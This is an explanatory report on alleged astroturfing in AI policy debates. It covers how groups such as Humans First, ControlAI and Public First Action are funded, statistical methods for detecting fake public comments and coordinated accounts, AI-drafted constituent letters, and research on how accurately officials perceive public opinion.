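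The protesters were real. More than 30 people marched in Kenilworth, New Jersey, through wildfire smoke and heavy rain in July, and Transformer's reporter spoke to several of them. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, was already opposing a local data center and didn't know who Kremer was. She had seen a Facebook advert for the event, but Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for it. A Targeted Victory employee claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated.

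However, these people don't show that conservatives have mobilized for AI safety. The Kenilworth protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and they were protesting over a data center. At a New York meeting in March, before the change of direction, Spitfire News found an audience that seemed to lean liberal and speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that liberals with anti-Trump signs came to the July protests. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that converting people had always been part of Trump's movement.

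A letter that Humans First released in May is better evidence of conservative support for AI safety regulation. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. A reporter can phone each of them to confirm that they signed. But they are political figures, so the letter doesn't show how many ordinary conservatives agree.

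### ControlAI's paid videos

ControlAI also pays popular creators, and videos made through these deals have drawn far more views than its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on the group's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

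ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defended the spending as a way to close an "awareness gap" with the public. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions on AI, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of a book on AI extinction. Green himself said "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", so his channel's sponsored episode is not evidence that he shares ControlAI's fear.

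Both parties acknowledge the payment, so the charge doesn't rest on inference. It concerns persuasion more than faked support, because ControlAI paid for an audience and didn't present the creators as citizens who had come forward on their own. The Inquirer article doesn't describe how the videos credited the sponsor. Viewers would need a clear disclosure in the video itself, a standard that Linke's and Madson's posts didn't meet.

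Other safety groups fund creators less directly. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required its creators to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society. They could post about jobs as well as extinction, so they had more freedom than if they had been given a script. But a follower who saw a creator switch from romance novels to AI would have wanted to know about the fellowship.

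The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns, behind job losses and damage to relationships. This is evidence against Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, because existential risk is the fear they spent the most on, so it should be prominent if he is right. The foundation has a reason to stress this finding, since it supports the case for more marketing.

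### Public First Action's donors

Public First Action has been accused of hiding money, not of inventing supporters. Anthropic barred the group from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Election filings show that the group gave $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors.

By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the original $20 million. If both figures are right, about $60 million came from other donors. Some donors, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave directly to the super PACs and so appear in public filings.

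Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to its super PAC, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is legal and common. Leading the Future's donor list isn't fully transparent either. Transformer found that the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor that can't legally spend on elections, had given it $100,000 through a separate company.

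Public First Action's spokesman described its work as elevating "the American public's call for AI safeguards". Independent polls do find that majorities want more regulation, so the group didn't need to invent it. But voters who see its adverts can reasonably expect to know that an AI company was its largest known funder, and that nobody outside the group can identify most of the rest.

### Were the September protests staged?

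In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) mocked a march past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September. The T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned the event and spent money on it, as the organisers of most marches do. Eastman called the marchers a "small but vocal contingent", and Torrez had counted about two dozen people at a rally in the city the day before. A sponsor trying to fake a mass movement would presumably have hired more people.

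The more specific accusation concerns another protest, held on 2 September outside a G20 meeting on AI in Chapel Hill. *College Kids Paid To Protest OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Stoll, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Wire, quotes an offer to "Get paid to protest Sam Altman at UNC", the University of North Carolina. The offer is a reason for suspicion, because paid protesters may not hold the views they express. On its own, though, it doesn't show how many protesters took the money or whether they would have come anyway. It also isn't evidence that protesters in San Francisco were paid, since the protests there had different organisers and no such offer has surfaced.

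The novelist Robin Sloan joined a July march in San Francisco under the same Stop the AI Race banner as the rally that Torrez covered. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes being drawn by one precise demand, that the head of each major AI company commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general. One blog post can't show that the whole crowd was genuine, but a reporter who suspects that a protest is staged can ask the people in it why they came, and paid recruits would probably struggle to answer so precisely.

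## How is an astroturf campaign detected?

An astroturf campaign hides its sponsor, but the letters, comments or posts it mass-produces for officials to see leave traces. Investigators compare the texts, ask the supposed senders whether they sent them, look for accounts that act together, and trace payments. Each method misses some campaigns and casts suspicion on some innocent people.

### The net neutrality comments

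In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

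Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to repeal net neutrality rules. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments and half a million fake letters to Congress, at just under 50 cents per message. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. According to internal documents, the goal was to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

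Even more fake comments supported the other side. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality, and the attorney general's office couldn't identify the source of another 1.6 million. Those comments and the broadband campaign's account for almost all of the fakes, but only the broadband campaign had a known sponsor posing as a crowd of citizens.

### Grouping near-identical texts

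Analysts had found much of this by the end of 2017, working only from the public comments. The simplest method is to measure how alike two texts are. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, a Pew Research Center report, used cosine similarity. Software turns each text into a list of counts, such as how often each word or character appears, and compares the two lists A and B:

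$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. If the software counts words, "protect net neutrality" and "protect strong net neutrality" share three words, which gives 3/(√3 × √4), or about 0.87.

Pew treated two comments as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.95, and found that only 6% of 21.7 million comments were unique. The cut-off is a judgment call. Two comments with the same sentences in a different order scored 0.98 and counted as a match. Two others, identical except that one ended with "I urge you to protect them", scored below the cut-off. A supporter who trims one line from a template can therefore look like a separate author.

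Someone who wants to avoid a match can do much better than that. HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017) describes a method that compares meaning instead of spelling. The analyst first combined exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million submissions to 2,955,182 different texts. Software then averaged numbers that stand for the meanings of each text's words, turning the text into a point in space, with texts about the same thing close together. A clustering program sorted the points into nearly 150 groups and left fewer than 800,000 comments ungrouped.

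The largest group of pro-repeal comments contained 1.3 million, nearly all worded differently. A program had apparently built each one from the same sentence frame by swapping in synonyms. This is easy to do, since a frame with 20 blanks and two choices for each gives more than a million versions. Ordinary text matching would have missed most of these comments.

The analyst also read a random sample of 1,000 comments that belonged to no group, and only three clearly favored repeal. The sample is good evidence of what people who wrote their own comments thought, but not of public opinion, because the comedian John Oliver had urged viewers to write in and defend net neutrality.

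### Asking the people who supposedly signed

Similar texts show that somebody organised the comments, but not whether the signers agreed to them. Researchers can check this directly by asking the signers. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017) reports that the Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 people whose names appeared on comments about net neutrality, and 72% said they hadn't posted them. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters, quoting each person's comment. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed repeal supporters denied writing the comment, compared with 4% of the net neutrality supporters.

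Techdirt concluded that nearly all the comments in favor of net neutrality were real, but the attorney general later found more than 9 million fake ones. The survey did not detect them because many used made-up email addresses, so the messages bounced. It could detect stolen identities among the comments supporting repeal because the real people could deny having written them. The low response rate among supposed repeal supporters was another clue that some of those comments were fake.

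A study for Broadband for America made the opposite mistake. Next TV's *Survey* reports that the study found 69.9% of the valid comments favored repeal. Next TV's *BFA Study* explains that the analysts had removed 7.75 million comments with fictitious email domains and 1.72 million from unverifiable foreign addresses. That left about 12.3 million, of which 8,595,090 were for repeal. The attorney general later counted more than 8.5 million fake comments from the sponsor's own campaign, so most of the comments counted for repeal were probably fake. The filter was good at removing comments from invented people, but it missed those submitted under stolen identities.

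Another quick check is to count how many different people submitted the same text. According to Radio World, the FCC chairman's office found that 7,568,949 comments consisted of the same sentence supporting net neutrality but came from only 50,508 names and street addresses, about 150 comments each. The teenager probably submitted most of them.

### Finding accounts that act together

Social media posts rarely come with an address, so researchers look at behavior instead. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, started from the incentives of the people who run fake accounts. They are usually employees with little interest in the cause, so they cut corners by copying messages, and they tend to post during office hours. The researchers turned this into a procedure:

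1. Collect the posts of all the accounts under study, with exact times, and drop accounts with ten posts or fewer.
2. Link two accounts if they post the same original message within one minute of each other.
3. Also link them if they repost the same message within one minute of each other at least ten times.
4. Flag every account that has at least one link.
5. Apply the same rules to ordinary users from the same country who are equally active, and preferably use the same hashtags, to see how many innocent accounts get a flag.

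The detection rules were tested on campaigns that Twitter had already exposed and on one run by South Korea's secret service. Across the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the rules caught 74% of the accounts on average. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, they caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users.

Rules with a 1% error rate can still flag more innocent accounts than campaign accounts. Suppose 20,000 accounts are discussing an AI bill and 200 of them belong to a hidden campaign. The rules would flag about 160 of the campaign's accounts and 198 of the other 19,800. The error rate would probably also be higher in a group that large, because each extra account adds another chance of an accidental match.

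The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. Twitter doesn't reveal how it finds campaigns, and if it looks for similar patterns, the study partly checked one detector against another. The South Korean case helps guard against this because the account names came from the agents' own laptops.

Not every campaign synchronises its posts. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that accounts in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns identified in 2019 shared links at nearly the same moment no more often than ordinary users, or only slightly more often. Later campaigns from both countries did so much more often, but a rule that looks for links shared within a minute of each other would have worked poorly on the early ones.

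### How much coordination is more than chance?

Two people who post about AI many times a day will post many of the same links even if they have never heard of each other. Researchers therefore need to know how similar two accounts would be without coordination.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top 0.001% of connections by similarity among 49,333 accounts, then examined each resulting group by hand. A fixed percentage cut-off is simple, but it always returns some pairs of accounts, even if nobody coordinated.

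*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) describes a way to test whether two accounts' sharing is more similar than chance would produce. The researchers list which account shared which item and shuffle the list 1,000 times, randomizing who shared what while keeping each account's number of posts and each item's popularity the same. If the pair is at least as similar in only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles as in the real data, chance would produce that much similarity about 3 times in 1,000, a p-value of 0.003.

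Comparing accounts' similarity with what chance would produce can change a first impression. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), two pairs of accounts from a Cuban campaign's dataset had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The less active pair's similarity was far above what chance would produce, but the more active pair's was below what random shuffling would typically produce.

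Testing pairs of accounts against chance produces many false positives when the number of accounts is large. A set of 49,333 accounts contains about 1.2 billion pairs. If a researcher tested them all and accepted any with a p-value below 0.001, more than a million would pass by chance alone.

### Error rates in recent studies

Researchers often grade a detector with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the campaign) and recall *R* (the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector finds):

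$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example of the AI bill, precision is 0.45 and recall is 0.8, so the score is 0.57.

Detectors perform worse on campaigns that weren't in their training data. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a detector on ten known campaigns totaling more than 160 million tweets. It scored 0.98 on later activity by the same campaigns but 0.71 on unfamiliar ones, mainly because it raised more false alarms. A legislator's office trying to spot a new operation would also be dealing with an unfamiliar campaign.

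*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested detection software on 26 known operations, using seven types of action, such as reposting a message or using a hashtag. The best overall version had a median score of 0.40, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. An investigator who found 40% of a campaign's accounts, but whose suspects were 60% innocent, would also score 0.40. That version's median rose to 0.62 when it used reposts alone. The researchers told the software how many accounts to look for in each campaign, which nobody knows in a live case.

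Whether a campaign can be detected also depends on which matches in timing count as chance. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions. Under the loosest, nearly all matches in timing count as suspicious, including those between people in one time zone who log on after work. The strictest allows for everyone reacting to the same viral post at once, but it also attributes much of the real coordination to chance. Detection looked feasible in 84% of the cases under the loosest definition and 36% under the strictest.

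Small campaigns are much harder to find. Give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the pair's p-value, so that unconnected accounts average zero. For a small campaign of *k* accounts among *n*, a fast test works only if the average score inside the campaign exceeds roughly:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

Among 10,000 accounts, a campaign of 101 needs an average score of 1 to be detected, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about one in seven. A campaign of 11 needs an average score of 10, or a typical p-value of about one in 60,000. The method could therefore miss a sponsor who uses a dozen careful accounts to lobby one committee, even though it catches a large, sloppy operation.

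Iannucci and colleagues also found that their software returned an unusually tight cluster in almost every dataset, whether or not the cluster was the campaign. A dense cluster of accounts in a diagram is therefore weak evidence of a campaign by itself. For example, *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* described cooperation between different governments' accounts, but a 2025 re-test that added ordinary users for comparison found no statistical evidence of it.

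### Tracing money, vendors and websites

These methods don't reveal who paid for a campaign. The New York attorney general could identify who paid for the broadband campaign because the office obtained internal documents, but it found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

Outsiders have to rely on public records. Election filings revealed Leading the Future's payment to Build American AI. The tax returns of US nonprofits can reveal similar links because they list the larger grants a group made and its five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. But a company that pays a nonprofit directly files no such return.

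Websites and contact details are quicker to check. Neighbors for Strong Communities is a new nonprofit that campaigned in 2026 for Flock's license-plate cameras in Knox County, Tennessee, and for the merger of the media companies Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) reports that Tennessee residents traced the local-sounding group to an address in Washington, DC, and a California phone number. Investigators also save copies of web pages in case a group removes them. Antell noticed that Neighbors for Strong Communities had removed its camera campaign from its website within two days.

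The next step is to look for shared vendors and staff. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the letter campaign used software from Influent, whose founder, Tanner Kelly, had registered as a California lobbyist. Kelly also wrote to Antell as the nonprofit's spokesperson, so the vendor and its client shared at least one person.

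This narrows down who did the work but doesn't identify the funder. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes the camera campaign as a partnership with Flock. The nonprofit said it designed and ran the campaign independently, while Flock contributed its experience with public safety technology. Whether Flock also contributed money is unknown. On the merger, the group denies that Paramount funds it "directly", which doesn't rule out funding through an intermediary. As with The Wire by Acutus and Leading the Future, a shared vendor suggests a connection but doesn't prove it.

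### Letters written by AI

Text comparison is becoming less useful because AI can word each letter differently. In July 2026 the same group texted Ashley Smith, who lives in the Knoxville area, asking her to support Flock's cameras. It offered AI help with writing an email to officials, but Smith noticed that the help was available only to people who said they supported the cameras.

In the merger campaign, Antell typed a message opposing the merger, and the tool turned it into a letter to California's attorney general supporting the merger, with an invented personal backstory. Kelly said this should not have happened, that the group had strengthened its safeguards, and that thousands of real Californians had taken part. The tool then went offline. Antell opposes the merger and, as Kelly pointed out, tested the tool on purpose, so the episode shows that the tool could reverse a message but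 not how often it did.

Schneier on Security (2021) noted that the 2017 fakes were detectable because they were crude. Copied letters match almost exactly, and even the 1.3 million synonym-swapped comments kept the same sentence structure. An AI tool that starts from each person's own answers can vary the length, order, tone and details of every letter. Comparing meanings may show that these letters share arguments, but letters from sincere people who read the same article also share arguments.

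AI also undermines a shortcut that helped analysts in 2017, when they treated unusual wording as a sign of sincerity. Supporters of net neutrality pointed out that almost all the individually written comments were on their side. Personalised AI letters would also look individually written, so an official who gives more weight to original letters than to form letters would favour campaigns with better software.

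Asking the sender is still the best way to check a letter. An office would learn more by sending the letter back and asking whether it says what the person meant than by asking "Did you write to us?", because someone who clicked through an AI tool that reversed their opinion would still answer yes to that. Unlike an AI agent filling in a survey, a constituent who wrote a letter usually has a phone number and an address in the district, so the office can reach them.

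A letter that AI drafted is genuine if the sender read and approved it, by the standard that Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) applied to fill-in-the-blank comments. The paper concluded that such comments aren't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed their own name. Comments under made-up names or misused identities are always fraudulent.

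### Innocent campaigns that look coordinated

On 19 July 2017, the FCC received 475,482 comments in a single second, nearly all of them variations on a text from battleforthenet.com. Pew called such bursts a sign of likely automation. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) explained that the campaign had gathered the comments on its site and submitted them together through the FCC's bulk upload option, which the agency had encouraged groups to use.

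The group also complained that Pew had conflated legitimate advocacy with fraud. The complaint was partly unfair, because Hitlin and colleagues had written that there was nothing inherently wrong or sinister about bulk filing. Rainie, in *Our Response to Concerns Raised About Our Analysis*, corrected two errors and rejected the rest of the criticism. But the timestamps alone couldn't distinguish the upload from fraud, and news reports were bound to leave out Pew's caveat about bulk filing.

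Opponents also falsely accuse open campaigns of faking support. The National Legal and Policy Center claimed that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had filed about 100,000 fake comments through its DearFCC tool. The foundation checked the suspect comments and reported that none had come through the tool, which had handled far fewer comments than that in total, though this rebuttal relies on the foundation's own count. Opponents could easily make a similar charge against ControlAI, whose supporters send thousands of emails through its website.

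Coordination is normal in politics. Vargas and colleagues compared their hidden campaigns with members of the US Congress, British MPs and academics, who promote the same bills or papers at the same time. Schoch and colleagues objected that politicians don't represent ordinary citizens well because staff run many of their accounts. They instead checked a real grassroots campaign, in which Germans encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and found no more co-posting than among random users. That result is encouraging, but the Germans wrote personal messages. A volunteer group that gives members a script and a posting time would probably get flagged.

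Matching texts and timing are therefore good evidence that someone organised a campaign, and poor evidence that its supporters are fake.

### Remedies and what they cost

The FCC's comment form had an email check in 2017, but Pew could confirm that comments had gone through it in only 3% of cases. The address example@example.com appeared on 7,513 comments. Agencies and legislators' offices have several other options, but none would have stopped every kind of fake submission.

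| Remedy | Would have caught in 2017 | Would have missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link the sender must click in an email | Invented addresses; stolen names whose owners ignored the email | Scripts that open disposable inboxes | Genuine senders who never click |
| Match names and addresses to official records | "Net Neutrality", the most common name on the comments | Stolen identities, because the details are correct | People missing from the records |
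| Proof of identity, such as an official login | Nearly all the fakes | Real people who sign something misleading | Privacy, expense, and fewer comments |
| Ask a random sample whether they wrote the text | Stolen identities | Invented people, unless bounced emails count against the total | Staff time; many people don't reply |
| Make bulk filers register and name their funder | Fakes that arrived through bulk uploads | Filers who use the ordinary form slowly | Paperwork for small groups; donors' privacy |

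Proof of identity is the strongest check on whether a person is real, but it discourages the people who have the most to lose by speaking up, such as employees who want to criticise their own industry. Agencies also publish comments, so any identity data they collected would need separate protection. Identity checks also don't address tools like the one Antell tried, where the person is real but the letter is wrong.

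Asking the named senders to confirm their letters works better for that problem. Antell asked Neighbors for Strong Communities to audit its past letters and email everyone who took part, so they could check what it had sent in their names. An office that receives 5,000 letters could contact a random few hundred of the senders, using the same sampling arithmetic as for petitions. It would have to plan for repeat attempts, since counting everyone who doesn't answer as fake would discount real letters from busy people.

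Penalties could deter some campaigns, but the 2017 case set a weak example. Under agreements with the attorney general, three lead generators had to pay $4.4 million and change how they run advocacy campaigns. Broadband for America spent about that much on its campaign, and the broadband companies paid no fine because the attorney general's office concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. A sponsor that keeps enough distance from its contractors might consider the risk of penalties acceptable.

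The simplest remedy is to ignore the number of comments. The FCC chairman's office argued in 2017 that "the commenting process is not an opinion poll", and if a regulator weighs only the arguments, a million copies of the same comment add nothing, whether or not they are fake. This puts honest mass campaigns at a disadvantage, because their main strength is the number of people willing to sign. It also gives an agency that would rather not hear from them a convenient reason to discount them.

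## Do officials misjudge what the public wants on AI?

A fake letter or a leading poll matters only if it changes what an official believes or does. To test how well officials know their voters, political scientists have asked them to guess poll results in their own districts. The guesses are often far off, usually in the same direction. Nobody seems to have published the same test for AI rules, so the evidence that officials misjudge the public on AI is indirect.

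### Guessing what voters think

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates in October 2014. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies, then compared the guesses with a survey that had asked 56,200 Americans the same questions.

| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess | Gap in points |
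|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Always allow abortion | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
| Same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |
| Let police question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |

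Politicians overestimated support for the conservative side on every issue. Uninformed guesses of 50% could explain much of the gap on background checks, but not the gap on assault rifles, where the average guess was further from 50% than actual opinion was, and on the opposite side. Politicians in both parties made this error, including those in close races, though Republicans accounted for much of it. Their guesses tracked differences in opinion between districts, so they knew which districts were more liberal but thought nearly all of them were more conservative than they were.

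The pattern also appears outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 81% overestimated how conservative voters were. The exception was immigration, on which Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was, so the direction of the error can depend on the issue.

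Newer work suggests that the way researchers ask exaggerates how badly officials misjudge the public. For *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians in early 2024 to place their average constituent on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, and to place 20 tokens along the same scale, each standing for 5% of residents. The single guess was 0.67 points too conservative on average, but the average of the tokens was only 0.19 points too conservative. Politicians who placed the tokens first also gave more accurate single guesses, which suggests that some of the original error came from answering in a hurry.

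The order of the tokens also showed that politicians tend to think first of constituents who resemble themselves. Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview about another study, describes a similar effect, in which "elites believe the public believes what they do". That study found less evidence of a general conservative bias. If this pattern holds, an official's own opinion of AI rules may predict what the official thinks voters want better than an assumption of conservative bias would.

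### What reaches a legislator's office

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative set of people. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. A 2009 memo from a group linked to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, advised supporters to "pack the hall" at town meetings so that representatives would feel that a majority opposed President Obama's agenda. The supporters were real people with sincere views, but the tactic was meant to exaggerate how many others agreed with them.

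Pilet and colleagues tested this explanation in their four countries and found little support for it. Conservatives there were no more likely than liberals to have contacted a politician, except on pensions. Skewed contact may therefore explain some of the American error without being the general cause.

Congressional staff take in most of these signals. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) describes how offices log every call, email and letter in a database, sort the messages by issue and position, and often use the totals when advising the member on a bill. Fake messages that staff don't catch therefore count as much as genuine ones. According to Broockman and Skovron, earlier field experiments found that a few dozen calls, or a single poll of the district, could change how legislators voted. Groups that want to influence a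 vote thus have a reason to fake both.

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 congressional offices. More than 80% called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to their advice, yet 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups were less accurate. The survey can't separate the effect of business from that of conservatism, since most of the business groups in it were conservative.

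The researchers also asked staffers to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. Among staffers told that the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 staffers, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions beforehand, so the exact differences are unreliable. Still, the result suggests that an AI company could gain more by asking its employees to write to Congress than a safety group could by asking its members.

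Another of their experiments tested the influence of campaign money. Staffers saw a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy, and reported only how many had done so. Half saw four items, and the other half also saw a fifth, "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% had changed their perspective after speaking with a donor. However, the standard error was 27 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 98%. The method is a clever way to ask an embarrassing question, but the experiment had far too few staffers to give a useful estimate.

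### Letters written by AI

The most direct test of whether legislators' offices recognise fake mail is a 2020 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University, described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, abortion, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and the AI's. The researchers counted replies, reasoning that busy offices wouldn't answer obviously robotic messages.

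In *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), legislators answered 17.3% of emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by AI. The gap was statistically significant but small. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but about four percentage points lower for the AI emails on policing, abortion and taxes.

A reply is weak evidence that an office believed a letter, because it may answer out of courtesy and give the letter no weight. The students also wrote their advocacy letters to order, not as concerned constituents. The experiment therefore shows that AI could imitate fake letters written by people almost perfectly, but not how either kind compares with genuine mail.

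Some legislators noticed clues. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Other letters mentioned nothing local, and some legislators represent so few people that they recognized a fake by its unfamiliar name. Today's models rarely make such mistakes, and a sponsor with a voter file could add real names and streets, so the 2020 result probably understates what a campaign could do now. Congressional offices have far more constituents, so they would also find it harder to notice an unfamiliar name.

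Kriner suggested that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. Meetings would keep out invented people, but they attract those who feel most strongly, which was the point of the Tea Party memo. A poll avoids that problem if the legislator's office can afford a good one and doesn't rely on a lobbyist's.

### What officials think about AI

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local US officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the surge of attention that followed ChatGPT's release. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and a majority of Republicans came to support it. Of the officials surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed about AI.

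For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Respondents from both parties broadly supported AI policy, but the response rate was about 2%, and the legislators most interested in AI were probably the most likely to answer. Case studies of state bills in the same paper suggest that the consensus has since narrowed, as lobbying became better coordinated and proposals moved from general principles to firm rules.

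Both surveys asked officials for their own opinions, not for a guess about the public's. Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions from an earlier survey of the public, so a researcher could compare legislators' answers with voters'. That would show whether legislators agree with voters, but not whether they know what voters want, since a legislator can knowingly disagree with them.

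Officials' own views are still a clue to what they think the public wants, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If three-quarters of local officials wanted AI regulated in 2023, most of them probably believed that the public did too, which fits the majority support that the Annenberg Public Policy Center later found. This is a reason to doubt that local officials misjudge public opinion on AI as badly as state politicians misjudged it on background checks. Members of Congress may differ, since AI companies lobby them far more than they lobby town councils.

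*Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI. This is a different failing from misjudging what the public wants, because an official who ignores voters may know exactly what they want. In that case, a better poll won't help.

### The vote of 99 to 1

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. The House had passed the bill on 22 May with the ban in a section of about 450 words. The House vote is weak evidence of what representatives thought voters wanted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, wrote afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known about the ban (Poynter, 2025).

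Senators had received many signals of opposition to the ban by the time they voted. Common Sense Media's poll and the nonprofits' petition had both shown public opposition. A bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states had signed a letter against the ban. The national associations of attorneys general and securities regulators objected, as did about 140 organisations and, according to the Cobb County Courier, 17 Republican governors.

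These signals all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say which moved the Senate. The governors and state lawmakers probably influenced the Senate more than the petition did, at least among Republicans, because senators could check who they were and many had known them for years. State officials also had their own reason to object, whatever the public thought of AI, because the ban would have taken away their power to regulate it. A revised version would have cost states federal broadband money if they kept regulating AI, which gave senators from rural states another reason to dislike it.

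The lopsided total also exaggerates how many senators had concluded that the ban was unpopular. Republican leaders had wanted the ban in the bill, but only one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it. They may have done so simply because they saw that it was going to lose.

Later events don't suggest that the vote convinced Republican leaders that voters would punish preemption. Toscano and Stone record that the leaders tried again to enact preemption later that year and failed. By then, the leaders could also cite polls showing support for a single national policy.

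The vote is even weaker evidence about AI safety regulation. A PolitiFact analysis published by Poynter found that most existing state AI laws concerned health care, government use, crime, employment, elections and the courts.

### The "crypto voter"

Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the crypto exchange Coinbase, has the clearest example of a supporter list that seems to have changed a political debate. According to Transformer, its list made it harder for politicians to dismiss the industry's story without seeming to dismiss some of their own constituents.

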